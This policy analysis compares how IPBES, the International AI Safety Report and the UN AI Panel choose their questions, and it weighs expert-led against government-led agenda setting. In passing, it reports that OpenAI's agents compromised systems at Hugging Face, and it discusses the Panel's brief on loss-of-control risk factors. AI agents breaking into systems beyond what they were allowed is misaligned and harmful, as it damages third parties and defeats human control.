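External reviewers examined IPBES at the end of its first work programme and recommended, among other things, separating the functions of the Expert Panel and the Bureau. The plenary considered their report in Paris in 2019. Stott and colleagues write that IPBES has since separated the functions, but that some uncertainty remains over who is responsible for scientific matters. This matters for the choice of questions because the Bureau, which is elected mainly to oversee administration, ranks the requests jointly with the Expert Panel.

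In the 2018 call, the UK had asked for a detailed evaluation of how people were using the first work programme's results. Seven years later, Stott and colleagues found that IPBES still monitored activities more than outcomes, so there is no good measure of how often governments act on an assessment.

The reviewers received 195 survey responses and interviewed more than 110 people. Overall, they found that IPBES produces credible science but needs to make it more specific and useful to governments. In the survey, 88% agreed that IPBES lives up to its principle of policy relevance, but the survey went to IPBES's own audiences, so ministries that ignore IPBES were unlikely to fill it in. The interviews drew more critical responses, with some respondents calling the summaries for policymakers too long, complex and academic. Officials in countries without spare staff cannot easily work out what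 a global finding means for them.

Treaties also differ in how they use IPBES reports. The CBD's scientific body follows a set procedure for considering them and proposing decisions, while other treaties have a looser relationship with IPBES. According to Stott and colleagues, the design of the request procedure also limits treaties' influence once they have asked for an assessment. Because IPBES guards its independence, they can do little more than comment on the scoping document and the drafts. Their needs may have changed by the time the authors finish, and IPBES does not always fit its timetable to theirs.

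Asking governments for questions may still help. IPBES assessments gave the Kunming-Montreal framework part of its scientific basis, and nobody knows how much governments would have used reports on subjects that scientists alone had picked. But the review suggests that a request at the start is not enough to make a report salient seven years later.

### Ecosystem services and "nature's contributions to people"

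Respondents told Stott and colleagues that IPBES reports often have to be "translated" for the treaties, because the reports follow IPBES's own conceptual framework and vocabulary. That vocabulary came out of a long dispute over what can be asked.

The platform's name includes "ecosystem services", a term that the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment made popular. Critics, including social scientists and the government of Bolivia, objected that it presents nature as a supplier and people as customers. Someone who starts from that view will ask how much a forest is worth and how to measure its loss. Questions about duties towards nature, who holds power over land, or peoples who regard a river as kin are harder to put in those terms.

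Several requests in the 2013 call fit this description. Belarus asked for methods of valuing ecosystem services, and Australia wanted to test a system of environmental accounts. But this is weak evidence that the vocabulary caused the requests, because environment ministries have to argue with finance ministries and would want such figures whatever IPBES called them.

IPBES responded first with a conceptual framework, adopted by its plenary in December 2013, that uses "Mother Earth" and "living in harmony with nature" alongside scientific terms. Maud Borie and Mike Hulme traced the negotiations in a 2015 article and found that Bolivia had been central to the change. IPBES later began to use the term "nature's contributions to people", which Sandra Díaz and colleagues defended in *Science* in 2018. They argued that natural science and economics had dominated work on ecosystem services, which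 had largely neglected other social sciences and local and Indigenous knowledge. The new term covers harmful contributions, such as disease, as well as useful ones. It treats culture as affecting how people see all of nature's contributions, whereas the older scheme had a separate category for "cultural services". Authors can use a general list of 18 categories to compare countries, or describe people's relationship with nature in a community's own terms.

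Rudolf de Groot, Robert Costanza and other leading researchers on ecosystem services replied that their field already covered all this, and that a new name would confuse policymakers who had just learned the old one. Their concern about confusion was reasonable, given what the treaties say about translation.

The wider framework has had some effect on what IPBES assesses. Its diagram has a box for institutions and governance. When the Expert Panel and Bureau reviewed the 2018 requests, they gave the first work programme's neglect of this box as a reason for choosing the theme on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss. The resulting assessment deals with subjects far from the pricing of services. Third World Network, a campaign group, summarises the causes identified in the report as disconnection from and domination over nature and people, concentrated power and wealth, and the pursuit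 of short-term gain. According to the group, many observers at the plenary identified with the report, which does not always happen with IPBES assessments.

Bolivia has had less success with a direct request. In the 2022 call it asked for an assessment of "living well in balance and harmony with Mother Earth", pointed out that the phrase comes from IPBES's own framework, and said that the CBD's parties had asked for the same thing. The plenary is not obliged to choose a subject because the framework includes it, and it chose monitoring, spatial planning with connectivity, and the second global assessment. The outline of the global assessment includes a chapter on different knowledge systems and the role of Indigenous peoples, so it may cover part of the subject. Many other requests failed in the same call, including the Nordic countries' proposal for a marine assessment, so competition for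 a few places may explain Bolivia's result just as well as framing does.

### The procedure since 2024

The fourth call closed on 31 May 2025. From the submissions, the Expert Panel and Bureau prioritised four topics: pollution, poverty, cities and climate change. They then advised the plenary not to start any of them yet, and in February 2026 the plenary agreed. This was unusual because members had previously been reluctant to shorten their list of requests.

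The main reason was money. The United States formally left IPBES on 6 February, during the session, leaving 152 members, according to the Council of the European Union. The chair, David Obura, said that IPBES had to raise another 2.5 million dollars a year to cover its budget. Governments also wanted to act on the midterm review first and make more use of existing assessments. Many delegations favoured pollution as a topic, but a new intergovernmental panel on chemicals, waste and pollution now exists, and Obura asked them to think about what IPBES could add to its work.

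The discussion turned to cheaper formats. A fast-track assessment costs about half as much as a standard one. Synthesis reports are shorter and need fewer authors, and technical papers do not go to the plenary for approval. IPBES has never used synthesis reports or technical papers. Some delegates wondered how much influence a paper would have without government approval. IPBES has published workshop reports without such approval, including a widely publicised one in 2020 on biodiversity and pandemics. Another came from a joint workshop with the IPCC on biodiversity and climate change. In 2021 the plenary thanked the organisers but neither welcomed nor took note of the report.

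Governments asked the Expert Panel and Bureau to propose which products to make, on what topics and when. To prepare the proposal, IPBES invited nominations for a three-day workshop of about 30 experts, tentatively in November 2026 (call reproduced in NF-POGO Alumni Network, *Call for nomination*, 2026). Governments and experts can then review the draft proposal, and the plenary will consider it in the second half of 2027. A government that sent a request in May 2025 will wait more than two years to learn whether work will begin.

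Fast-track assessments were supposed to shorten such waits. Stott and colleagues found that these assessments gave authors little time to exchange ideas or understand what policymakers needed, and gave reviewers only one round to comment on the chapters. Governments have asked for a study of the experience with them so far. In February, governments also decided to give themselves an extra review of the summaries and chapters of the two fast-track assessments still under way, which will slow both.

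## Who chose the questions in the AI reports so far

IPBES has a procedure for governments to request topics, though it is slow. The founding rules of the two international bodies that assess AI, the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel, include no such procedure. Governments decided the purpose of each body and excluded military AI from the UN panel's work, but experts choose the questions. In the International AI Safety Report, one expert, the chair, makes the final choice. At the UN AI Panel, all 40 members do.

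### The chair of the International AI Safety Report

Governments chose the broad subject. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the principles and procedures for the first report, gives the objective as a shared understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems. It does not specify which systems count as advanced. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, and his writers chose to cover general-purpose AI, so the reports exclude systems that do a single job, such as reading X-rays, even if their errors could do serious harm.

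Under the procedures, the chair makes the final decisions on the scope, the members of the writing group and the content, including the wording. Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one person. The panel meets at least twice while each report is being prepared and comments on drafts. The chair seeks consensus among its members and, if they cannot agree, decides himself. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

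A government's nominee can urge Bengio to add a chapter but cannot make him do it. At the IPCC, by contrast, any member government can hold up an outline until the others meet some of its demands.

These procedures formally covered only the first report, in its interim and full versions, and the UK had promised to review them before any further reports. When the UK government last updated the page that hosts the procedures, in July 2025, it logged only a new list of advisory panel members. The arrangement probably carried over to the 2026 edition, since the experts who wrote that edition also had full discretion over its content.

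Bengio and his colleagues organised the 2026 edition around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do and how that might change, what emerging risks it poses, and which ways of managing the risks exist and how well they work. These broad questions leave almost everything to the writers, so the list of chapters shows more about the agenda. The first full edition, in January 2025, had separate chapters on the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has none of these, because its writers concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A narrower report can go deeper and is easier to keep up to date. But a government that cared most about the gap between countries lost that chapter without a vote, and could only have objected.

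The UK keeps some influence through the secretariat, which advises the chair on which writers to appoint, collates the advisory panel's comments and helps make the report suitable for policymakers. The UK government also set the dates for the first two publications. Each of the three reports so far came out shortly before an international AI summit, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, so the summit dates have in effect set the deadlines.

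The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, said the UK-led report accomplished a great deal in a short time but had a narrow scope and a limited set of stakeholders. Only about 30 countries have a seat on the advisory panel, mostly because they attended the Bletchley summit. The others, including most developing countries, do not have even an advisory role.

### Five drafts of a UN mandate

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly, which includes every member state, agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and left the details for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on those details in 2025. Governments' influence over the Panel's agenda grew with each version of the text until May, and later versions removed most of that increase.

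| Text (2025) | Who would choose the topics | How governments could influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Elements Paper, 28 February | The Panel | Suggest areas to assess, through the Global Dialogue |
| Zero draft, 19 March | An Expert Committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General | Make suggestions at the Dialogue, which its co-chairs would pass on |
| First revision, 15 May | The Panel's 40 members | Give input twice a year in a "Plenary on AI"; make suggestions at the Dialogue |
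| Second revision | The Panel's 40 members | Give their views once a year in the General Assembly |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The Panel's 40 members | Give their views up to twice a year in the General Assembly |

The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summed up consultations with governments and other groups in January and February. It included the idea that the Panel could issue short briefs whenever it thought them necessary. The zero draft left this out, but the first revision restored it and the final text kept it. The Global Dialogue, where governments also meet companies, researchers and campaign groups, could suggest "potential areas of assessment" to the Panel.

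The zero draft, the first full text of a resolution, would have given the Panel two parts. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital governance, describes an Expert Committee that would define the research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the Panel published. Governments, through the General Assembly, would also have elected a 40-person Advisory Committee, twice the size of the Expert Committee, which would have contributed to this work but not controlled the agenda.

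In its response to the zero draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, welcomed the small size of the Expert Committee and the exchange of ideas between the Panel and the Dialogue. It also wanted the text to make clear that the Panel would only distil existing knowledge rather than do new research. Later drafts confined the Panel to existing research, though the ICC may not have been alone in asking for this.

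Governments came closest to a formal role in setting the agenda in the first revision. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a Plenary on AI would have met twice a year as a subsidiary of the General Assembly to discuss the Panel's work and provide input to it. It would also have elected half of the 20-member committee that appointed the Panel. CADE's summary does not mention any power to approve an outline or a text, so this plenary would have been much weaker than the IPCC and IPBES plenaries. Outside the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) went further that month by proposing a council that could amend the Panel's reports by a two-thirds majority.

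The drafters dropped the plenary in the second revision. Instead, the UN General Assembly would hold a yearly "interactive dialogue" at which the Panel would give an update and hear governments' views. Less conspicuously, the drafters also removed a way for participants in the Global Dialogue to suggest subjects to the Panel, which all three earlier texts had included, and they did not restore it. The Dialogue's co-chairs still write a summary of each meeting, but nobody has to send it to the Panel or ask for the Panel's view of it.

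The UN General Assembly raised the number of exchanges to up to two a year in the final resolution. The Panel's co-chairs must report and listen, but they do not have to adopt suggestions or explain why they reject them.

The military exclusion became firmer late in the drafting. In the second revision, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the agreement behind the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The final text expressly limits the activities of both the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain. The exclusion covers more than autonomous weapons, and in its July report the Panel treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain.

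### What the negotiators disagreed about

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the positions behind these drafts in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc argued for what he calls a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and for governments to have more say in nominating the experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for governments to influence the Panel.

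His account fits the drafts. The Plenary on AI in the first revision looks much like the link that developing countries wanted, and its removal looks like a concession to richer countries. But Oweke represented one of the parties, and the drafts do not show who asked for which change. The richer countries did not get everything they wanted either, because the General Assembly appoints the Panel's members, and the Secretary-General, who recommends them, must give "due consideration" to governments' nominees.

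The countries with the fewest AI experts wanted a government channel. A country with no AI laboratory and few well-known researchers can hardly influence an expert body through its scientists, so its diplomats are its best route. But IPBES's experience suggests that having a channel would not have been enough, since few of the poorest countries have used the one there.

The two sides agreed much more readily on keeping technology companies away from the Panel's work. Governments also wanted UN agencies, which compete for money and mandates, to provide only administrative and logistical support. They were unwilling to leave this support to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution calls for "system-wide capacities" instead. That office nevertheless coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which also includes staff from other agencies. According to the Panel, the secretariat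 does not direct the scientific work. In July, three people from the UN University also helped the Panel with editing and drafting, and they answered to the Panel on content.

Governments could not agree on how the Panel should work either. In Oweke's account, they adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency, which left the Panel's elected leaders to write the rules of procedure. The experts therefore also decide how a topic gets onto the agenda. At the IPCC and IPBES, the member governments made their rules of procedure.

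### The objections of the United States

The United States did not block the resolution, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

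The US representative called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and criticised how the Secretary-General had chosen its members. She also warned against giving authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. None of these objections concerned the Panel's topics, so letting governments put questions to it would not have addressed them. It might have given the US more to object to, because China and Russia could have put questions to the Panel too.

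According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The dispute therefore matters for the Panel's work, because the companies that hold much of the evidence it needs are subject to a government that opposes the Panel. The two US members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still take part in the Panel's decisions, including those about topics, as the other members do. The US government can also still speak when the Panel reports to the Assembly.

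### How the Panel chose its seven domains

The members of the Panel chose the themes of the July report themselves and formed a working group for each, as Bengio explained to the General Assembly on 19 June. They looked for the most pressing themes relevant to policy, on which countries would need to cooperate. The seven domains were:

- AI science and its likely course
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
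- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of that session, gives more detail on the method. Members ranked the working groups by how much they could contribute to each, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The Panel discussed the report's structure and scope at a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, where it also set up a small editorial group for urgent decisions. Before publication, each member could approve the report or have a disagreement stated at the end, and all of them approved it.

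Bengio has much less power at the UN than in the International AI Safety Report. He can overrule the report's advisers, but at the UN, as he told the Assembly, no member can veto what the majority thinks.

The members' backgrounds probably influenced the list. A panel of 40 machine-learning engineers would probably not have made child safety one of its seven domains. According to the UN's transcript of the report's launch, Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, was asked about AI's threat to journalism. She also brought up its impact on people, said the Panel has a working group and experts on the subject, and added that the Panel had discussed a separate brief on children.

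Governments may also have influenced the agenda indirectly. In the resolution, the Assembly named seven subjects for the Global Dialogue, including human rights, capacity gaps and the transparency of AI systems. The Panel's FAQ lists five of them, almost word for word, as issues its members could examine. One is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. Negotiators added it after the second revision, and the July report has a full-page box on it.

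The exchange on 19 June was the first between the Panel and the Assembly, and it took place only twelve days before the report came out. Governments could see the outline but could hardly change it any more. They still asked for a great deal:

- India wanted the Panel to give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks.
- Nepal called for AI's environmental footprint to become a core priority.
- The United Arab Emirates asked whether the report covered people with disabilities and the use of AI in humanitarian work.
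- South Korea hoped the Panel would identify which existing frameworks for governing AI still work and where new challenges remain.

Some of these subjects were already in the draft. Pakistan said more generally that governments could engage more substantively if they knew the likely scope early.

Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, the largest bloc, asked whether the report would contain concrete and actionable recommendations, and China hoped the report's recommendations would be practical. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would politicise it very quickly. All these governments had agreed to a non-prescriptive mandate ten months earlier. A formal call for questions might have revealed this misunderstanding before the experts started writing.

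The UK asked how the Panel would set priorities for its three-year term and avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report. The resolution does not settle either point. Bengio mentioned a possible mechanism for consulting experts and other groups outside the Panel, but did not say whether governments could use it to propose topics.

### Planned briefs and an offer to governments

At the same session the EU proposed nine topics for thematic briefs: recent developments in AI, the environment, human rights due diligence, education, labour markets, children, cybersecurity, malicious use by non-state groups, and AI's positive contribution to development and well-being. Ressa answered by listing the topics the Panel had already discussed: the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of instruments for governing AI, and applications in fields such as space, quantum technology, the courts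 and financial markets.

Only two of the EU's topics, the environment and children, clearly match that list. The Panel published the same list in its July report, so the EU's proposals had apparently added nothing to it by then. They may have come too late, or the Panel's members may have preferred their own ideas. The Panel did not explain its choice, and no rule required it to. By contrast, when IPBES experts pass over a request, governments can read a paragraph explaining why.

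In the July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also promised to take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". That offer goes further than the resolution, which contains no procedure for setting tasks. The General Assembly could presumably set them by adopting another resolution. It is much less clear what would happen if one government, or a group of them, sent the Panel a question, and whether the Panel could decline.

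The offer does not necessarily conflict with the Panel's independence. Its members have promised, as UN experts, not to accept instructions from any government when performing their duties. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel works under a similar rule and still spends much of its time on tasks that governments set, because its members alone decide the answers. But governments there make their requests through formal decisions, while the UN AI Panel has made its offer without a comparable procedure. The first governments to accept the offer may end up creating one.

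### The first brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, of 21 September 2026, to the incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, rather than to the environment or child safety. The Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), does not mention who proposed the subject or when the members agreed on it. No government had to approve the choice, because the resolution allows the Panel to issue briefs "as it deems necessary". In July the Panel had written that its briefs would cover pressing issues as they arose, "including but not limited to" those on its list.

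The brief came out between seven and twelve weeks after the agents' activity ended in July. None of the bodies discussed so far works this fast. The IPCC took less than three years to produce its report on 1.5 °C of warming, which was fast by its standards, and IPBES has a two-year track for urgent subjects. If the Panel had needed the Assembly's agreement at one of their exchanges, which happen at most twice a year, it might have had to wait months to start.

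The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would appear as world leaders gathered in New York for the Assembly's yearly high-level week. Oweke had already observed that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Less scrutiny may be acceptable for a short text on a single event, since the Panel can correct the text in its next annual report. It would be harder to defend for a subject with a large and disputed literature, such as AI's effect on employment.

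The choice also delayed work on other topics. No second brief appears to have come out by early December, not even on the environment, which the Panel had put first on its own list. The EU had proposed a brief on the environment, and the topic mattered to Nepal and the United Arab Emirates. The Panel's 40 members have other jobs, so work on one urgent subject leaves them less time for the rest.

The brief shows that experts who control their own agenda can react quickly, but it is weak evidence that they choose differently from governments, because many governments would probably have asked for a brief on this incident. In June, the EU had proposed cybersecurity and recent developments in AI as topics, and had asked how the Panel would respond to events between annual reports. Bengio has also worked on loss of control for years. When Poland and Latvia asked in June which risks people underestimate,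 he named, as his personal opinion, the failure to prepare for the different paths the technology might take. Nothing published indicates that he proposed the brief, and the other members had to agree to it. But a sceptical government cannot check how the Panel chose its topic, and Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, had questioned the Panel's independence within days.

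The Panel has less freedom over the timing of its annual report. The resolution ties the report to the Global Dialogue, and the web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists the Dialogue's next meeting for May 2027. Governments therefore cannot delay the report by arguing about its date, as some have done at the IPCC. In 2026 the fixed date gave the Panel about three months from its first meeting, so it published a preliminary report on selected issues instead of a full assessment.

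### Who holds which power

Experts lead both AI assessments, but governments influence them in different ways. For the International AI Safety Report, advisory panel nominees from about 30 countries see drafts and can have their objections printed. At the UN, every member state can speak, but the resolution gives none of them a draft to read before publication. A country on the advisory panel may therefore have more influence on the International AI Safety Report than on the UN report, even though the UN body is the one that governments formally created together.

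| Power | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Granting the mandate | UK government, with the countries at the Bletchley summit | General Assembly, which excluded military AI |
| Proposing topics | Chair, writers and advisers, including government nominees | Panel members; governments can offer views in the Assembly |
| Wording the questions | Chair and writers | Panel members |
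| Approving the outline | Chair | Panel members |
| Choosing the authors | Chair, advised by the secretariat | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Setting the deadline | UK government for the first report; later editions preceded AI summits | General Assembly for the annual report; the Panel for briefs |
| Approving the text | Chair; government nominees can have dissent noted | Panel members, by broad consensus, with the option to record dissent |

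## The arguments for each side, premise by premise

The UN AI Panel's members choose their own questions, and Yoshua Bengio has the final say over the questions in the International AI Safety Report. Whether governments should have more control depends on a few claims about how scientists and governments behave. Researchers have tested some of these claims, mostly outside AI.

The case for an expert-driven assessment goes roughly like this:

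1. The most useful assessment covers the most serious risks, including those that few people have noticed.
2. Experts see new risks sooner than governments, and governments cannot ask about risks they have not heard of.
3. Readers trust the science less if governments control the questions.
4. Experts can settle on questions faster than governments can.
5. Therefore an assessment will cover serious risks earlier, more credibly and more promptly if experts choose its questions.

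The case for a policymaker-driven assessment has a similar shape:

1. An assessment does little good unless governments use it.
2. Governments rarely use findings they did not ask for.
3. Governments accept findings more readily when they chose the questions.
4. Collecting questions from every state gives poorer countries a voice they would otherwise lack.
5. Therefore an assessment will have more influence, and serve more countries, if governments choose its questions.

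Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise of either argument, and one can believe both. The disagreement is about the premises in between.

### Who sees the risks first

Climate change is the usual example of scientists raising the alarm. Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss signs of warming, and the activity that followed led to the creation of the IPCC in 1988, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website. If governments had been asked for questions in 1980, they would probably have submitted few about the climate.

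A comparable case in AI is recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will design better successors, which then design still better ones. According to the UN's transcript, Bengio said at the launch of the July report that computer scientists had foreseen this problem in the 1950s and 1960s. AI now writes most of the code for new systems at the leading companies, and some people who work there think AI could match the best human researchers within two years.

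Early warning matters more in AI because of what the Panel and the International AI Safety Report call the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but AI changes faster than researchers can study it. A government that acts early may restrict something harmless, but by the time the evidence is conclusive, it may be too late to prevent irreversible harm.

Bengio gave the labour market as an example. A study of AI's effect on jobs takes a year or two, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Recent studies find a small effect, which is stronger among young people and appears in some countries but not others. Nobody can yet tell whether it will become large. A labour ministry that waits for a clear pattern will ask about it late, whereas an expert who follows the field can raise the question while the signs are still weak.

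Experts who have to agree with one another may still leave out early warnings. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, called the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Requiring consensus therefore makes it harder to include the risks with the least evidence. It limits questions less than findings, since a panel can raise a question and report that nobody knows the answer. The July report did this for AI's effects on the wider economy and for chemical and biological misuse.

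Experts also miss things that other people notice. Inshore fishermen off Newfoundland saw their cod catches fall while the official assessments still relied on data from the offshore fleet. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) suspect a similar blind spot in the UN Panel. They find that the July report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives much less space to harms from systems already in use, which they write matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but object that the Panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

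A more varied panel reduces this problem, and the UN's panel includes economists, doctors, a philosopher and a journalist. The journalist, Maria Ressa, had watched disinformation spread in the Philippines for a decade before she joined. But the panel's 40 members cannot have seen everything that 193 governments and the people they govern have seen.

The people who first see what is happening in AI often work for the developers. Ressa said private companies made 91% of the notable models of 2025. The OECD essay reports that over 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2022, while fewer than 20% stayed in academia, down from 42% in 2011. Neither a minister nor a professor could have asked about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face until one of the companies disclosed it. Governments do have an advantage here because they can pass laws requiring companies to share information,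 while a panel of volunteers can only request it.

The claim that experts see risks first is strongest for technical AI risks, especially those from systems that do not exist yet. It is weaker for effects on workers, schools and elections, which ministries and the public may notice first. It is wrong for anything that only a developer's own staff can observe.

### Findings nobody asked for

One failure, such as that of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, cannot show how often governments ignore reports they did not request. But several studies have measured how often officials use research and examined what affects whether they do.

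Doerte Doemeland and James Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, found that more than 31% of the Bank's policy reports had never been downloaded and almost 87% had never been cited. This shows how easily an institution's reports go unread, but not that a request from a government would have helped.

Simon Innvær and colleagues (2002) reviewed 24 studies covering 2,041 interviews with health policymakers. In 13 of the studies, policymakers said that personal contact with researchers helped them use research. Timely, relevant research was also cited as helpful in 13 studies, and summaries with policy recommendations in 11. The UN Panel makes no recommendations, so it lacks one of the features these policymakers valued.

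A Canadian survey fits less well with the demand-driven case. Réjean Landry, Moktar Lamari and Nabil Amara (2003) asked 833 officials in government agencies about their use of university research. Researchers' focus on users' needs did not explain use, but links between researchers and officials did, as did officials' efforts to obtain research.

Evidence of what governments did is worth more than interviews and surveys, which record what officials remember or like to say about themselves. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they told mayors about research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers work. The mayors had not commissioned this research, but hearing about it made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. By contrast, the 30 US cities in *Bottlenecks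 for Evidence Adoption*, by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, had run their own trials with a specialist team. They adopted the tested changes in only 27% of the 73 trials, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they adopted.

These results count against a strict version of the premise. Governments sometimes use findings they never asked for and often neglect findings they did ask for. Contact, timing and ease of adoption seem to matter more than who posed the question. But a request usually brings contact and a deadline, so the demand-driven design may work for these reasons even if the request itself does little. Each study also concerns officials within a single government, and the last two concern inexpensive changes such as letters. These settings are very different from negotiations over AI among rival states.

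### Whether independence leads to irrelevance

*Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists*, a commentary, makes the sharper claim that scientific independence is "often a recipe for political irrelevance" on global issues. A reader shared it on an effective altruism forum with the permission of its author, whom the post calls Hadrien. He is probably Hadrien Pouget, who made a longer version of the case with other researchers.

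*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that governments need to see their own perspectives in a report, as well as scientific rigour, before they will treat it as a basis for international action. It considers involving governments in the drafting the surest way to achieve this, and therefore advises the UN to have scientists and governments write its reports together, much as the IPCC does. The paper accepts that this would make the reports slower to produce and less independent, and suggests that a separate, expert-led body cover the risks of the most advanced systems every year.

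They also predicted that a UN process led purely by scientists might dilute the content on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The UN then set up a panel close to the one they advised against, so its first year is a partial test. The dilution has not happened so far, judging by Tucker and colleagues' complaint that catastrophic risk gets too much attention. Legitimacy is harder to assess, because the General Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, but more than 70 countries did not vote for them.

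Bengio is the most prominent opponent of the irrelevance thesis. At the launch, an AFP journalist pointed out that the IPCC had spent its early decades describing the science and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that the UN had created the Global Dialogue to discuss policy, and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the Panel. He thinks truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep a "clean separation".

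The IPCC's troubles also weaken the thesis. Bremer and Wagner write in *A Model at its Limits* that the IPCC arguably faces an identity crisis, and that many people inside and outside it see a persistent disconnect around its work. The Green European Journal's *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics* concludes that agreement on the science does not necessarily improve decisions. If the assessment body with the most government involvement has this problem, insulation from governments cannot be the only cause. A defender of the thesis can reply that cutting emissions is unusually costly, and that the IPCC would have achieved even less without government involvement. Both claims are plausible, but there is no comparable body to test them against.

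Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks a panel's findings can become irrelevant to policymakers if the panel is completely isolated from them, and can lose their credibility if policymakers are too involved. He therefore thinks a panel has to find a balance and keep adjusting it. This is sensible, but it leaves open who should choose the questions.

### How governments received the AI reports

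The July report was the first test of whether governments would take up findings from a UN panel whose questions they had not set. The Panel presented it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants discussed the findings in four groups, on opportunities, AI divides, safety and human rights, according to *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* by ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that coordinated the preparations. These groups did not follow the Panel's seven domains.

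The public reaction was friendly. Secretary-General António Guterres stressed the Panel's findings on the speed of AI, the concentration of power and AI-generated falsehoods. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that participants called for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. Xinhua's Chinese-language report described the Panel's findings as an important reference for the discussion. IISD wrote that the Panel's report gives governments an evidence base for building policy.

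None of these accounts mentions a government disputing a finding or promising to act on one. They come from a UN agency, China's state news agency and a policy institute that follows UN processes, all of which tend to report such meetings favorably. The Dialogue was not binding, so the delegations risked nothing by being courteous. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) points to a rift over AI that remained despite the friendly reception in Geneva.

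Outside the conference, reactions were more mixed. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the panel's report for treating poorer countries as participants in governance and acknowledging the role of Chinese open models. It also listed subjects the report barely covered: shared public computing power, export controls on chips, liability for harm by AI agents, copyright, and how tax and social security should adapt if AI takes over work. Governments have to decide most of these, so the list is a fair guess at what a call for questions might have added. McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) was more critical.

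The International AI Safety Report has been around for longer, but no one appears to have studied systematically how governments use it. The clearest evidence of its use comes from California, where an expert group advising the governor adopted its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects in a June 2025 report. That September, partly on the group's advice, California passed a law on the transparency of frontier AI companies. Scientists who met in Singapore in 2025 used the International AI Safety Report as a starting point for a list of research priorities, and the UN Panel took up the report's idea of the evidence dilemma.

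In these examples, people borrowed concepts, which is a real but modest kind of influence. California did not help commission the report or choose its questions, so its example also shows that a government can use findings it did not request. By contrast, the UK commissioned the report but joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration days after the first full edition came out. The declaration was about much more than the report, so the refusal does not prove that the UK rejected the findings. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, several of whom worked on the California report, caution in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025) that evidence does not inevitably inform policy.

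The claim that unrequested findings go unused is too strong for AI. Governments read the two AI reports because they were already worried about the subject. They may be less willing to use unrequested findings that would be expensive to act on.

### Ownership of the questions

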